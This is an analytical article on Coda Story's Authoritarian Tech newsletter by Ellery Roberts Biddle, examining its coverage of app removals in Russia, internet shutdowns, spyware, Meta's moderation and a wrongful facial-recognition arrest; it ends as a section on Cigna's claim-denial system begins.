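# Ellery Roberts Biddle's Authoritarian Tech newsletter at Coda Story

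## What the newsletter was and who wrote it

Authoritarian Tech was Coda Story's weekly newsletter about how people in power abuse technology. Coda Story is a nonprofit newsroom registered in the United States. Ellery Roberts Biddle, a senior editor there, wrote the newsletter from November 2022 or slightly earlier until at least February 2024. Several other Coda journalists wrote it before Biddle. Each edition normally had a lead essay, a few short news items from different countries and a reading list.

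Some terms come up in nearly every edition. A platform is a company's service, such as Facebook, YouTube or an app store, that people use to publish or get material. Digital rights are human rights, such as free expression and privacy, as they apply to the use of technology. An internet shutdown is a deliberate cut to internet or mobile service, usually ordered by a government or an armed group. Facial recognition software compares a face in an image with those in a database to suggest whose it is.

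The newsletter sometimes used the word "spyware" loosely. Spyware is software that someone secretly installs on a phone or computer to read its contents and follow its user. Biddle (2023), in *AI advances shock and awe regulators, Saudi Arabia jails Wikipedia editors*, reported that just before Myanmar's 2021 coup, the Israeli firm Cognyte had won a contract to supply monitoring services to the country's state telecommunications agency. The headline calls this a spyware deal, but the system taps calls on the telephone network and needs nothing installed on the victim's phone.

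### What Coda meant by "authoritarian tech"

Natalia Antelava cofounded Coda in early 2016 to cover the gradual weakening of democratic institutions. According to *The Big Tech Heel Turn* (2025), a Columbia Journalism Review podcast episode, she had not expected the technology industry to be such a big part of that story. But autocratic governments were benefiting from compliant Silicon Valley companies, and journalism had become entangled with some of the same firms.

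Coda later opened a reporting channel, a standing section of its website, called Authoritarian Tech. In the launch text, Coda promised to report on how governments abuse AI, facial recognition, digital tracking and social media, and how these technologies strengthen autocratic regimes. That brief is fairly narrow, since it focuses on abuse by governments and mainly on the benefits to autocracies.

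A writer at Coda Story soon gave the phrase "authoritarian tech" a much wider sense, in a newsletter that dates from about August 2019, judging by the news it lists. The main example was the Hamlet Evaluation System, which the US military was running by 1967 to collect data on small settlements across Vietnam so that commanders could follow the progress of the war. The writer described the core of authoritarian tech as the "abstraction of life into a digitally stored data trace", a phrase from an article in the journal *Security Dialogue*. The writer argued, roughly, that corporations and governments with political aims shape the tools people use, that those tools shape how people see the world and what they think is politically possible, and that power therefore moves away from citizens and toward "unaccountable product designers, government censors, and technocrats".

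In Biddle's time, Coda Story described the newsletter in each edition as following the abuse of technology by powerful people and its consequences for everyone else. This description is easier to work with than a definition based on turning lives into records, which would include a census, though few people would call a census authoritarian for that reason alone. Coda's description applies under any type of government, so it covers elected officials and chief executives as well as dictators. It does require abuse, which a writer has to show case by case.

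Coda's choice of stories matched the wider sense of the term. In the winter of 2022–23 Coda Story ran pieces on a British supermarket that scanned shoppers' faces and added some of them to a secret watchlist, and on American grocery chains, including Kroger, that sold data from customers' discount cards. Biddle took the same line in a 2023 edition, *Smoking gun evidence of state surveillance tech in the U.S. and Mexico*, objecting to the habit of treating mass surveillance as something that only countries like China and Russia do. Biddle cited documents that the American Civil Liberties Union had obtained by suing the FBI. They showed that the FBI and the Defense Department, working with academic researchers, had wanted to develop facial recognition that could follow millions of people. Although wanting to develop such a system is some way short of using one, the documents undercut the idea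 that only autocracies want to.

Using "authoritarian" in this wide sense can hide the difference between people who can avoid or challenge surveillance and people who can't. A shopper who dislikes a supermarket's cameras can go to another shop or complain to a regulator, while a dissident in Myanmar whose calls the army is tapping can do neither. The strength of each edition therefore depends on how carefully Biddle showed who held the power and what they did with it.

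### The writers and the dates

Coda's archive lists the newsletter's editions without dates, so they can be dated only from the events they cover. It lists fourteen editions from roughly July to October 2022. Frankie Vetch signed nine, Erica Hellerstein three, and Rayan El Amine and Rebekah Robinson one each.

The earliest known edition under Biddle's name is *Apple bows to Beijing, again; Turkey blocks social media after Istanbul blast*, from mid-November 2022. It discusses the censorship that followed a protest banner on Beijing's Sitong Bridge the month before. Biddle may have signed one or two other editions in the preceding weeks. The fifteen most recent editions in the archive, from October 2023 to February 2024, all carry Biddle's name.

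The newest of them is about the death of the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny and looks back at the removal of his team's voting app from Apple's and Google's stores. Biddle wrote it around February 21, 2024, five days after his death. Coda Story republished it as an article, with a closing note that described it as the most recent edition of the weekly newsletter and did not mention an ending. The exact first and last dates of Biddle's run are uncertain, as is what happened to the newsletter afterwards. The reporting channel continued. Coda Story's *Authoritarian Technology* (2026), the channel's news feed, includes a May 13, 2026 article on Brazil's attempts to regulate large technology companies.

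### An edition from February 2023

On Monday, February 6, 2023, a magnitude 7.8 earthquake struck Turkey and northern Syria. Biddle wrote *Twitter falters in Turkey, Pakistan blocks Wikipedia* about three days later, when aftershocks were continuing and the death toll had passed 15,000.

The edition opens with short items, starting with a paragraph on the earthquake. The next covers a new law in Tibet that makes it a crime to post material the authorities consider separatist or "anti-socialist"; Biddle noted that little had appeared about it in English. For an item on Pakistan's block on Wikipedia over supposedly blasphemous articles, Biddle spoke to Farieha Aziz, who leads the Pakistani advocacy group Bolo Bhi. Aziz saw the block as a show of strength by the telecommunications regulator before an election, and said such sudden measures scare off investors in the country's technology sector.

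The lead story is about Twitter and the rescue effort. People trapped under rubble had tweeted their addresses. Ugur Kursuncu, a computer scientist at Georgia State University, told Biddle that researchers collect tweets in bulk through the company's API, which lets outside software retrieve data from Twitter. They then process the tweets and pass what they learn to rescue teams, as researchers did after Typhoon Haiyan in the Philippines and during floods in southern India.

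The first obstacle was that most Turkish internet providers began blocking Twitter on Wednesday, so people could reach it only through a VPN, which routes a connection through another place. The second was that Twitter, which Elon Musk had bought the previous autumn, had just announced that it would restrict the API and charge researchers heavily for it. The API was only half working and yielded a few hundred tweets a day.

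Kursuncu's colleagues found a way around the limit on the Monday and in twelve hours gathered 30,000 tweets with some information about people in need. An online form that relief workers had set up in a hurry drew 1,400 entries. The figures establish that Twitter held a great deal of information that the form did not. They are less clear than Biddle thought, because dozens of tweets may concern one collapsed building, and nobody had counted how many rescues followed from either source.

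Musk said he was closing the API to fight malicious bots, but Biddle doubted this would work, since the operators of serious bot networks would pay for access. Biddle's larger complaint was that aid organizations had come to rely on Twitter's data as a kind of public infrastructure, though a private company had always controlled it and could withdraw it at will. This point holds regardless of how one interprets the 30,000 tweets. Biddle also presented a state's censorship order and a company's prices as two obstacles to the same rescue, and often returned to that pairing. For readers who wanted to act, the newsletter linked to an open letter from the Coalition for Independent Technology Research, a group of researchers and journalists contesting the change.

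Other editions from that winter follow the same structure and end with the reading list. In *Bolsonaristas riot, Meta blocks 'dangerous' dead people, sedition laws silence Hong Kongers*, from January 2023, Biddle described how Facebook took down posts about the death of the Philippine communist leader Jose Maria Sison within seconds. Meta, Facebook's parent company, had Sison on its list of "dangerous" people and organizations. Biddle inferred that the software was removing any post containing a listed name, conceded that Meta needed some such list, and asked readers to send more examples. The speed of the removals is good evidence that they were automated but weaker evidence that every mention disappeared, since people complain about posts that vanish and have no reason to report the ones that stay up.

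### What the headlines were about

In the early months, Biddle's headlines each listed three stories. By October 2023, each headline named a single essay, and a line underneath summarized the other items. The headlines and summaries listed by Coda Story give a fair idea of what Biddle focused on in the last fifteen known editions.

AI or OpenAI comes up in eight of the fifteen editions. Israel, Gaza, the West Bank or Palestinians come up in seven, in large part because of the war that began in October 2023. Meta appears in five, usually because of content it removed or left online. The editions also cover spyware cases in Poland, Greece and India, and network shutdowns in Gaza, Pakistan, Senegal and Sudan. Elections are another regular subject, including those in Bangladesh, Taiwan, Pakistan and Venezuela.

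The newsletter covered much of this before Biddle took over. Of the fourteen editions from 2022, six mention Facebook or Meta in the headline or summary, and three mention spyware. In *Women are the primary targets of Iran's surveillance state*, Vetch reported that an Iranian official had indicated that facial recognition cameras would identify women who broke hijab rules. A few months later, Biddle pointed readers to a *WIRED* report that officials might already be doing it. AI was a new subject, which none of the 2022 headlines or summaries mentions. OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of that November, just as Biddle was taking over, and by January Biddle was complaining that there was too much excitement about it and that American lawmakers were, as usual, behind.

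At the end of 2023, Biddle argued in *Black box AI and the death of the digital public square* that people on social media had behaved as if they had rights there. They protested when a company censored them or let others harass them, and the company occasionally gave in. But companies were building the most consequential AI systems out of public view, and users who cannot see how a system works have little to organize around. Biddle wondered what would become of the idea of digital rights.

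In the same edition, Biddle wrote about nearly 200 people in Nairobi whose job was to screen violent posts. They had sued Meta over pay, conditions and dismissals, and had voted to form a union. Biddle found this hopeful, and noted that AI also relies on this kind of human labor. Workers can evidently put pressure on a company even where its users cannot.

### Before and after Coda

Before the newsletter, Biddle had worked as much in advocacy as in journalism. Biddle began covering internet access problems in Cuba in 2010 for Global Voices, an international network of writers and activists, joined its staff in 2013, and was its advocacy director from 2015 to 2019. *Ellery Roberts Biddle*, a short biography from the think tank New America, says Biddle edited more than 2,000 stories at Global Voices.

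According to Ranking Digital Rights' *Welcome Ellery and Aliya*, Biddle was also editor and lead writer of the Netizen Report, the network's weekly roundup of digital rights news. It is the obvious model for the Coda newsletter. A *Netizen Report* from February 2014, by Biddle, ElGohary and colleagues, opens with street protests in Turkey against a law that let the government block online content without a judge. Biddle would open with the Turkish state and the internet again nine years later. Brief items follow under headings such as free expression, surveillance, copyright and industry. One covers Venezuela's blocking of Zello, a walkie-talkie app that protesters were using. Another is about the surveillance of Martin Luther King, a subject Biddle returned to in a reading list in January 2023.

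Five people contributed to the 2014 issue, which gives most stories two or three sentences and contains little argument. At Coda, by contrast, Biddle wrote in the first person, telephoned experts and spent half the edition or more on one case. That left room for explanation, and also for the kind of inference that the Sison story depends on.

Biddle's other work helps explain why companies get so much of the blame in the newsletter. In 2017 Biddle led a multi-region study of Free Basics, a Facebook app that gave phone users free access to a limited set of websites. In 2020 Biddle joined Ranking Digital Rights, which, according to Tech Policy Press' *Ellery Roberts Biddle*, "evaluates the world's most powerful tech companies against human rights standards". There Biddle and Nathalie Maréchal wrote *It's Not Just the Content, It's the Business Model*, a report whose title summarizes its position.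 Someone with that background will not accept obeying local law as enough to show that a company has behaved well.

After Coda, Biddle became editorial and policy lead at Meedan, a technology nonprofit that supports collaborative journalism. Biddle's biography on the events site Agor (*Eventi di Ellery Roberts Biddle*) also mentioned a forthcoming coauthored book on holding AI systems accountable. MIT Press published the book, *Auditing AI* (Sandvig, Aidinoff and colleagues, 2026), on April 21, 2026, and it is free to read online (ESC Center, *Auditing AI Book Released*). *Auditing AI* explains why and how to audit AI systems. Biddle is one of its eleven authors, and it is Biddle's most recent known publication. The ESC Center at the University of Michigan commissioned the book, and Matias (2026), in *Book: Auditing AI*, credits Christian Sandvig with bringing the group together at the Institute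 for Advanced Study to write it.

An audit in this sense tests how a system behaves in real use. According to Penn Engineering's *Opening AI's Black Box*, an interview with another of the authors, auditors try to find out whether the system works as its designers intended, whether the design itself is flawed, and whether the system does harm that nobody foresaw. The cases in *Auditing AI* include drones that hit civilians by mistake, hiring software that prefers men, and false arrests after facial recognition systems misidentified people with dark skin. *Auditing AI* also describes audits that led governments and companies to change their practices, which is a more practical answer to the black box than Biddle offered in December 2023.

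## An app removed, a network shut down, phones hacked: technology against political opposition

In *How Big Tech let down Navalny*, the edition on Navalny's death, Biddle recalled that Apple and Google removed the Navalny team's Smart Voting app from their Russian stores in September 2021, just as a parliamentary election was starting. Biddle called this a decision to side with Putin.

### How Smart Voting picked candidates

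Smart Voting was a way of concentrating protest votes. Half of the 450 seats in the State Duma, Russia's lower house, go to whoever gets the most votes in a district, even if that is far less than half. Suppose United Russia, the ruling party, has 35 percent in a district and three rivals have 30, 20 and 15. United Russia wins, although 65 percent voted against it. If half the supporters of the two weakest rivals switch to the strongest, that candidate wins with 47.5 percent. Navalny's team chose the candidate in each district who seemed most likely to beat United Russia and asked everyone to vote for that person. Voters using the 2021 app entered their district and got the candidate's name, according to Eckel, a reporter at Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty.

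Navalny's team recommended candidates with little regard for their politics. Its picks for the Duma included 137 Communists, 48 members of A Just Russia, 20 nationalist Liberal Democrats and only 10 from the liberal party Yabloko. As Eckel pointed out, most of these parties are opposition parties in name only and rarely vote against the Kremlin. So even a very successful Smart Voting campaign would have taken seats from United Russia without necessarily giving Putin many real opponents in parliament.

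The strategy had worked before on a small scale. In the 2019 election for Moscow's city legislature, 20 recommended candidates won, and United Russia fell from 38 of the 45 seats to 25. According to one research paper Eckel cited, the strategy had improved opposition candidates' results by 5.6 percent on average.

Biddle also wrote that people credited Smart Voting with costing United Russia its majority in "state legislatures" in Novosibirsk, Tambov and Tomsk in 2020. These were actually city councils. The political scientist Turchenko reported in *Unpacking the results of the Russian elections of Sept. 13* that United Russia kept its majority in all eleven regional parliaments that held elections that day. In the Novosibirsk region it won 27 of the 38 district seats. Smart Voting's candidates did well in the cities, taking 19 of 27 district seats in Tomsk and 16 of 18 in Tambov, though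 Turchenko thought it too early to say how much the recommendations had contributed. The party that gained control of Tambov's council was Rodina, which had a reputation for loyalty to the Kremlin, according to the Kyiv Post.

### How Apple and Google came to remove the app

A Moscow court had already banned Navalny's organization as extremist. On August 19, 2021, the state internet regulator, Roskomnadzor, cited the app's links to that organization and ordered Apple and Google to disable it, according to Meduza's *We know this stuff is complicated, but* (2021). Both companies left it up for four weeks. Navalny's team published its recommendations on September 15. The next day, the regulator threatened the companies with huge fines, and their representatives met members of a committee from the upper house of parliament. Also on September 16, a senior lawmaker said company staff could face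 criminal charges, according to Meyer's *Apple and Google's removal of opposition voting app in Russia draws ire* (2021). Both companies removed the app in Russia on September 17, the first of three days of voting.

Apple told Navalny's team that the app included illegal content and that developers were responsible for obeying local laws. A day later, Google blocked some of the team's YouTube videos in Russia, and Google Docs listing the recommended candidates also became unavailable there. The messaging service Telegram dropped the Smart Voting bot. Its founder, Pavel Durov, said Telegram had followed Apple and Google because app developers have to follow their rules, The Moscow Times (2021) reported. If Durov was being honest, the two app stores' decision also deprived Navalny's team of a channel that neither company owned.

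### Whether obeying the order was wrong

The companies told Navalny's organization that they were acting on a legal order. Biddle asked what legitimacy such an order has when a government has clearly written it to target its top adversary. Biddle did not spell out the reasoning, but presumably a law deserves some respect because it applies to everyone and an independent court can review it, and neither is true of an order meant to stop one politician from organizing votes. The Kremlin also needed Apple to remove the app from its store, which in Biddle's view made the company part of the censorship.

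A later ruling gives this argument some support. In July 2025, the European Court of Human Rights found in its *Judgment concerning Russia* (2025) that Russia had violated freedom of expression in its legal proceedings against Google for refusing to remove YouTube content. According to OVD-Info (2025), a Russian human rights group, the content included videos from Navalny's channel, and the judges found the fines, which ran to billions of roubles, disproportionate. The case concerned demands from 2022, not the app, but it confirms that an order can be valid in a Russian court and still breach human rights law, and that Google sometimes refused to obey.

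Biddle wrote that the companies obeyed in 2021 because they wanted to keep doing business in Russia. The essay does not mention the threats to their staff, which reporters had described well before 2024. A person close to Google told Meyer that officials had threatened to imprison its local employees, and sources told the New York Times that the authorities had named particular people. In March 2022 the Washington Post reported, as quoted in iMore's *Apple pulled Navalny Smart Voting app after Russian FSB agent visit*, that agents had gone to the Moscow home of Google's top executive in Russia and told the executive to remove the app within 24 hours or go to prison. Apple's representative in Moscow faced similar threats, according to Fox Business' *Russian agents threaten Google, Apple representatives with prison time*, which also drew on the Post. These accounts rest on anonymous sources,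 but several news organizations obtained them, and they agree that staff were threatened.

This makes "side with Putin" an unfair description of what happened on September 17. A manager in California who kept the app online would have risked a colleague's freedom. The threats do not support the Kremlin's claim that the companies simply complied with the law, since normal law enforcement does not involve agents visiting an executive at home with a 24-hour deadline. They suggest that the companies made their more serious choices earlier. In *Sideswiped*, Feldstein and Weiss (2021) argued that Apple and Google had earned substantial income in Russia for years and that neither was willing to leave. Russia also ordered 13 large technology companies in 2021 to keep employees in the country, where the police could arrest them, according to *Putin's prewar moves against U.S. tech giants laid groundwork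 for crackdown* (Miller and Menn, 2022).

Feldstein and Weiss wanted platforms to resist illegitimate requests more and to be more open about the pressure on them. Asking for openness is reasonable, at least once the employees are safe. But when the Post questioned the companies in 2022, Apple declined to answer and Google did not respond directly.

Biddle noted that the app reappeared in Apple's store after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, and concluded that whatever reason Apple had for removing it had "suddenly evaporated". Russian law had hardly become more lenient towards Navalny by then, so the app's return is good evidence that Apple had not removed it solely because of the law. It does not show whether Apple had feared for its staff or for its Russian sales, which it had paused by then.

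### How much difference the removal made

Biddle called the companies' decision "an important part of why Navalny's plan failed". The election results make that hard to establish. United Russia took 324 of the 450 seats, enough to change the constitution on its own. By Eckel's unofficial count, 13 of the recommended district candidates won. Opposition activists alleged widespread fraud, and several Moscow races flipped to United Russia when officials announced the electronic votes after long delays. Grigory Golosov, a political scientist who studied Smart Voting with Turchenko, told Eckel that it could give a candidate only a small boost, which might be decisive in a free and fair election. The list of names also remained available elsewhere.

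Biddle put a related question to Tanya Lokot and Marielle Wijermars, two scholars of internet policy in the region. They replied that it might be "a bit too deterministic" to call dependence on technology platforms the team's downfall, because Navalny's organization had expected censorship and built alternatives. Biddle deserves credit for including this answer, though it fits poorly with the essay's claim a few paragraphs earlier. The team seems to have been less ready for this setback. According to Feldstein and Weiss, its spokesperson, Kira Yarmysh, said they had never expected such an about-face from companies like Google.

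Lokot and Wijermars added that alternatives had become harder to find since the invasion, as platforms left Russia and people came to rely on VPNs. The experience of Russia's independent media fits this. GIJN's *How Tech Platforms Are Suffocating Watchdog Journalism in Russia* reports that Facebook traffic to The Insider, an investigative outlet that Russia blocks, fell to zero a few months into the war. Facebook told the outlet's founder that it had decided not to promote political content.

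Apple kept obeying Russian orders after Biddle's essay. A month later, in March 2024, it removed another app from Navalny's team, as reported in Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Apple bows to Kremlin pressure to remove leading VPNs from Russian AppStore* (2024). The app, Foton-2024, randomly picked one of Putin's three opponents for the user to vote for. Apple removed 7 apps at the Russian authorities' request in 2022, 12 in 2023, 171 in 2024 and 1,213 in 2025. The 2025 figure, from Meduza's *Apple removed 1,213 apps at Russia’s internet regulator’s request in 2025* (2026), is more than half of all the apps Apple removed for governments that year.

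In late 2024, Apple defended the removals by saying that disobeying might force it to close its store in Russia, and that the US government had encouraged it to stay because its services help democratic principles. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Apple reveals it bowed to Kremlin pressure to remove 190 apps* (2026) printed this defense with a partial list of the 2024 removals, including about 98 VPN apps and one app from Radio Liberty. Apple's argument has some merit, since a store with some useful apps is better for Russians than no store. But the store would help democracy mainly by offering VPNs and independent news, so the argument gets weaker each time Apple removes one of those apps.

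### An app that tracked immigration agents in the United States

Under pressure from the US attorney general, Pam Bondi, Apple removed the app ICEBlock in October 2025, citing "safety risks". ICEBlock let people report sightings of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) agents and warned others nearby. It had been out since April and had hundreds of thousands of downloads, according to WBHM's *Legal experts condemn Apple bowing to White House’s request*. Bondi said the app put agents in danger for doing their jobs, while its developer, Joshua Aaron, maintained that it was no different from other software that relies on crowdsourced data, as Welch and Strohm (2025) reported in *Apple Pulls ICE-Tracking Apps on Justice Department’s Urging*. Apple later said it had acted on concerns, some of them from the Trump administration, about agents' safety after a shooting at an ICE office in Dallas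 that killed two detainees, according to Sellers (2026) in *Apple says it removed the ICEBlock app over fears of agents’ safety*.

In both countries, the government wanted an app removed, and two American companies controlled the only app stores that most phone owners use. The safety argument is better than anything the Kremlin offered, because someone could use an agent's location to attack them. The other large difference is that an American court ruled against the government, and no Russian court would have done so for Navalny's team. The maker of Eyes Up, an app similar to the American one, sued the US government, and a judge found that the government's demands to remove the app had probably violated the maker's right to free speech. The government then settled, according to AppleInsider's *Trump administration backs down after pushing Apple to pull ICE tracking app* (2026).

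### Shutdowns in Pakistan and Sudan

Biddle's *In Pakistan, Senegal and Sudan, networks are down* described in February 2024 how Pakistan's government defied a court to disrupt an election. Networks had gone down several times during the campaign, mostly close to online events for candidates of Pakistan Tehreek-e-Insaf (PTI), the party of the jailed former prime minister Imran Khan. PTI was popular with young voters and campaigned heavily on social media. Advocates feared more outages and went to the Sindh High Court, which prohibited network disruptions about two weeks before the edition came out.

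On February 7, the day before the vote, bombings at election offices in Balochistan province killed 30 people. The Interior Ministry demanded a suspension of the networks "to maintain the law and order situation", and hours before the polls opened, mobile service went off across most of the country. Voters struggled to find their polling places, and election workers and observers could not coordinate by phone.

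Opposition candidates did not believe the ministry. Jibran Nasir, a lawyer running in Karachi, said the country's "power brokers" opposed people's right to information and their freedom of expression. Ammar Rashid, a campaign worker for the small Awami Workers Party, noticed that the networks were still off at 2 a.m. and suggested the supposed threat would last as long as there were election results to influence.

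The bombings cannot explain the outages before February 7, and it is not obvious why attacks in one province called for a shutdown in most of the others. Still, a government might honestly fear that attackers would use phones to coordinate or to set off explosives. Rashid suspects vote tampering. Turning off the networks would make tampering harder to detect, but that does not show that anyone tampered.

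The same edition covered Sudan, where it was less clear who was responsible. The country had been at war since the previous April, and its internet had been down for several days. Staff at the two largest telecom operators told Reuters that the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), the paramilitary group fighting the army, had cut it off. The RSF denied this. Both sides had caused shutdowns before, but Biddle thought the RSF looked guilty because it controlled Khartoum, where both operators are based. That is a fair inference given what the staff said, but it is not proven. Most people in Sudan could not call for help, many could not get at their money, and they had no ministry or court to turn to.

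In Gaza, a further difficulty was determining whether anyone had ordered an outage. In a January 2024 edition, *When Meta censors Palestinian content, is it really a glitch?*, Biddle asked the network analyst Doug Madory about a blackout that followed Israeli airstrikes and had lasted almost a week. Madory said it was the seventh since October 7 and that Israel was understood to have caused some of the earlier ones deliberately, to coincide with military operations. Biddle replied, in effect, that people in Gaza were offline either way, but anyone who wants to hold a government responsible needs to know whether an outage was deliberate.

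Shutdowns have since become more common. Rosson and Anthonio, in *Rising repression meets global resistance*, a March 2026 report from the digital rights group Access Now, counted at least 313 in 52 countries in 2025, up from 304 in 2024 and 289 in 2023. Myanmar had 95 in 2025, the most of any country, while India had 65, Pakistan 20 and Sudan 3. Armed conflict was the most common trigger, with 125 cases. These figures include blocks on single platforms, such as WhatsApp, as well as cuts to whole networks. They don't measure how many people each shutdown affected, so Sudan's 3 may have done more harm than Pakistan's 20.

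Satellite internet has not been a reliable way around shutdowns, though some people hoped it would be. Access Now recorded 14 shutdowns of satellite services in 2025, up from 4 the year before. Courts have had a little more success. In 2025 the court of ECOWAS, the West African regional bloc, ruled that an internet shutdown in Senegal was unlawful.

### Apple's warnings in India

In early November 2023, Biddle reported in *Will a new regulation on AI help tame the machine?* that Apple had just warned nearly 20 people in India, including opposition politicians and a handful of journalists, about attacks on their iPhones. Apple thought the attackers looked state-sponsored.

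Biddle wrote that it was too soon to say whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi's party was behind the attacks, but that there was evidence the government had "all the tools it needs". The evidence was a list, leaked in 2021, with the phone numbers of more than 300 Indian journalists, politicians, activists and researchers. Biddle described it as a list of phones targeted with Pegasus, spyware made by the Israeli company NSO Group.

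Biddle was right to separate what a government could do from what it did, and was more careful here than with the RSF. But the list is slightly weaker evidence than Biddle suggested. A number's presence on it does not show that anyone broke into that phone, and the list does not name the customer who was interested in the number. The claim that the government had the capability was therefore also an inference, though a reasonable one, since few others would want to watch so many of Modi's critics. The summary line above the edition, "mobile spyware strikes again in India", was less carefully worded, since Apple had warned of attacks that may not have succeeded.

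Amnesty International provided firmer evidence at the end of December 2023, when it reported that its technicians had found traces of Pegasus on the iPhones of two Indian journalists who had received Apple's warnings. This identified the spyware but not who had targeted the journalists with it.

### Meta and Palestinian posts

When Meta removed Palestinian posts, it usually blamed its own mistakes rather than citing a court order. In the January 2024 edition, Biddle interviewed Ashraf Zeitoon, Facebook's head of public policy for the Middle East and North Africa from 2014 to 2017. Since the start of the war in Gaza, people had complained about suspended accounts, posts that quietly lost their audience, and translations that confused "Palestinian" with "terrorist". Meta often called these problems glitches. Zeitoon did not accept that explanation from one of the world's richest companies,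 with some of the world's best engineers.

Zeitoon's explanation was that Israeli officials had worked for years to influence the company. In 2016 Facebook and Israel's Ministry of Justice announced an agreement to fight online incitement. A unit in the ministry looked for posts that broke Facebook's and Instagram's rules and reported them to Meta. Former intelligence officers working with the government had developed an app that encouraged its users to do the same, and some 200,000 people had signed up. Zeitoon also said Israeli pressure had led the company to hire someone close to the government as its representative. But he doubted that executives' personal ties to Israel were the cause, and thought Mark Zuckerberg cared mainly about money and his legacy.

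A Meta spokesperson, who declined to be named, replied that Zeitoon had left nearly seven years earlier and had no direct knowledge of how the company made decisions. The spokesperson said that Meta applied its policies equally around the world and that it readily admitted making errors. Any suggestion that employees' citizenship affected its decisions was "offensive and simply inaccurate", the spokesperson said, since both Israelis and Palestinians worked on its teams.

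Biddle conceded the point about Zeitoon's absence but argued that current staff rarely speak to reporters any more. That is a good reason to interview a former executive, though it does not make his knowledge more recent. But Meta's reply mostly addressed a charge about citizenship rather than Zeitoon's main charge, which was about a government's access to the company. The statement Biddle printed did not mention the ministry's unit.

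There is independent evidence that Meta made mistakes and that its system was harder on Palestinians. An earlier audit, which the Columbia Journalism Review described, found that a contractor had mistakenly blocked searches for #AlAqsa, a hashtag that refers to a Muslim holy site in Jerusalem, after confusing it with the name of an armed group. The audit also found that Meta's rules were more likely to affect Palestinian and Arabic-speaking users because they relied on lists of terrorist organizations that focused disproportionately on Muslims. In October 2023 The Intercept (2023) cited a Wall Street Journal report that Meta had not been using its software for detecting hostile speech in Hebrew on Instagram comments, because it had too little data for the software to work properly.

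Meta has said that it never intends to suppress a community or a point of view, but Access Now's *It's not a glitch* argues that the documented removals suggest otherwise. The removals are better evidence of unequal treatment than of intent to silence Palestinians, because a company can produce the same pattern by spending too little on one language and relying on a skewed list for another. Zeitoon's charge of Israeli influence would be easier to judge if Meta published how many posts the ministry's unit reported, how many of those it removed, and how many it later restored.

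## A wrongful arrest, denied insurance claims and the warnings of human extinction

The November 2023 edition that covered Apple's warnings in India opened with the case of Randal Reid, a 29-year-old Black man. Biddle wrote that police outside Atlanta had pulled him over about a year earlier and arrested him for a crime in Louisiana, a state he had never visited. He spent six days in jail before the authorities admitted their mistake.

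### How a match became an arrest warrant

In June 2022, someone used a stolen credit card to buy two purses for more than $8,000 at a consignment store outside New Orleans. Biddle called this a robbery, but it was card fraud. According to Reid's lawsuit, which Fortune (2023) described, a detective at the Jefferson Parish Sheriff's Office obtained surveillance video of the buyer, relied solely on a facial recognition match when asking for a warrant, and did not run even a basic check on Reid.

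In the affidavit, the detective wrote only that "a credible source" had identified the man as Reid. According to a New York Times report copied in the AI Incident Database, a person with direct knowledge of the investigation confirmed that the source was facial recognition software. None of the arrest documents mentioned the software, so a judge reading them could not have known to ask how reliable it was.

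The sheriff's office had a contract with Clearview AI, a New York company that sells mainly to local police. According to The Marshall Project (2023), Clearview's database held more than 30 billion photos, which the company took from the internet, mostly social media, without the consent of the people in them. Biddle wrote that Clearview's software had misidentified Reid. The contract makes this likely but does not prove that Clearview's software produced the match.

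A database of that size makes this kind of error hard to avoid. Even if the software confused two strangers only once in a billion comparisons, a search through 30 billion photos would turn up about 30 pictures of people who merely look like the suspect. A match can therefore give a detective a name to look into, but it is poor grounds for an arrest. Biddle added that research had repeatedly found such software less accurate on darker skin, and that nearly all the people known to have been wrongly arrested in this way in the United States were Black.

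In May 2025 the sheriff's office settled Reid's lawsuit for $200,000, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 515*.

### Testing AI products or banning some uses

Biddle told Reid's story because President Biden had just signed an executive order on AI. Biddle wrote that the order required companies to have experts deliberately try to make their products fail or cause harm, a practice called red teaming, and to share the results with the government before release. Biddle wrote that this could, in theory, stop the deployment of tools like Clearview's.

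It could not have done so, because the duty did not cover Clearview. It applied to companies developing what the order called dual-use foundation models, meaning very large, general-purpose models that could seriously threaten national security, the economy or public health. The order's initial threshold was 10^26 computing operations in training, with a lower one for models trained mainly on biological data. Software that only matches faces is not general-purpose and needs far less computing power. Companies the duty did cover only had to report their test results, and the order gave no agency the power to block a release over bad results. Another part of the order dealt with AI in policing, mainly by asking the attorney general for a report. President Trump revoked the whole order on January 20, 2025.

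Albert Fox Cahn, who ran the privacy group Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, had a different objection. He told Biddle that a growing number of companies sell audits "to the highest bidder" and approve nearly anything a client shows them, which makes abusive practices look safe and allows them to continue. He called Clearview a textbook example of the practices that worried him. His objection is to auditors being paid by the companies they audit, so it does not rule out the independent audits that Biddle later helped write a book about.

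Biddle preferred the approach of the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, which lawmakers were then still negotiating and which would ban some uses of AI outright. Sarah Myers West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the industry's power, gave the example of biometric surveillance in public spaces, which identifies people by their faces or other bodily features. She thought the public should be able to refuse a technology it considers too harmful without having to test it first.

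Biddle wrote that this kind of surveillance would soon be "flat-out illegal in the EU". The European Parliament had voted for something close to that in June 2023, but national governments wanted exceptions, and the final law has three. Police may use live facial recognition in public to look for missing people and victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation. They may also use it to prevent a terrorist attack or an imminent threat to someone's life, or to find suspects in certain serious crimes with a maximum sentence of at least four years. A national law must allow the use, and a court or independent authority normally has to approve it beforehand.

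The ban has applied since February 2, 2025, but it would not have protected Reid, because it covers live identification and the detective used recorded video. The Act allows searches of recorded footage but, in a rule that fits Reid's case almost exactly, forbids police to take a decision with adverse legal consequences for someone based solely on a match. That rule was due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the group of rules it belongs to, possibly until December 2027.

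A less famous clause, also in force since February 2025, prohibits AI systems that build facial recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting photos from the internet. Clearview built its database this way, so Biddle and West were right that a ban can cover a product, in this case Clearview's, that the American testing rules missed. But the immediate cause of Reid's arrest was that a detective did not check a lead, and a police department can require such checks without waiting for an AI law.

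### How Cigna's PXDX system denied claims

In July 2023, Biddle's *The AI apocalypse might begin with a cost-cutting healthcare algorithm* discussed a class action that patients in California had just filed against Cigna, one of the largest American health insurers. The lawsuit was about PXDX, short for "procedure to diagnosis", a system through which Cigna refused payment for medical tests and treatments.

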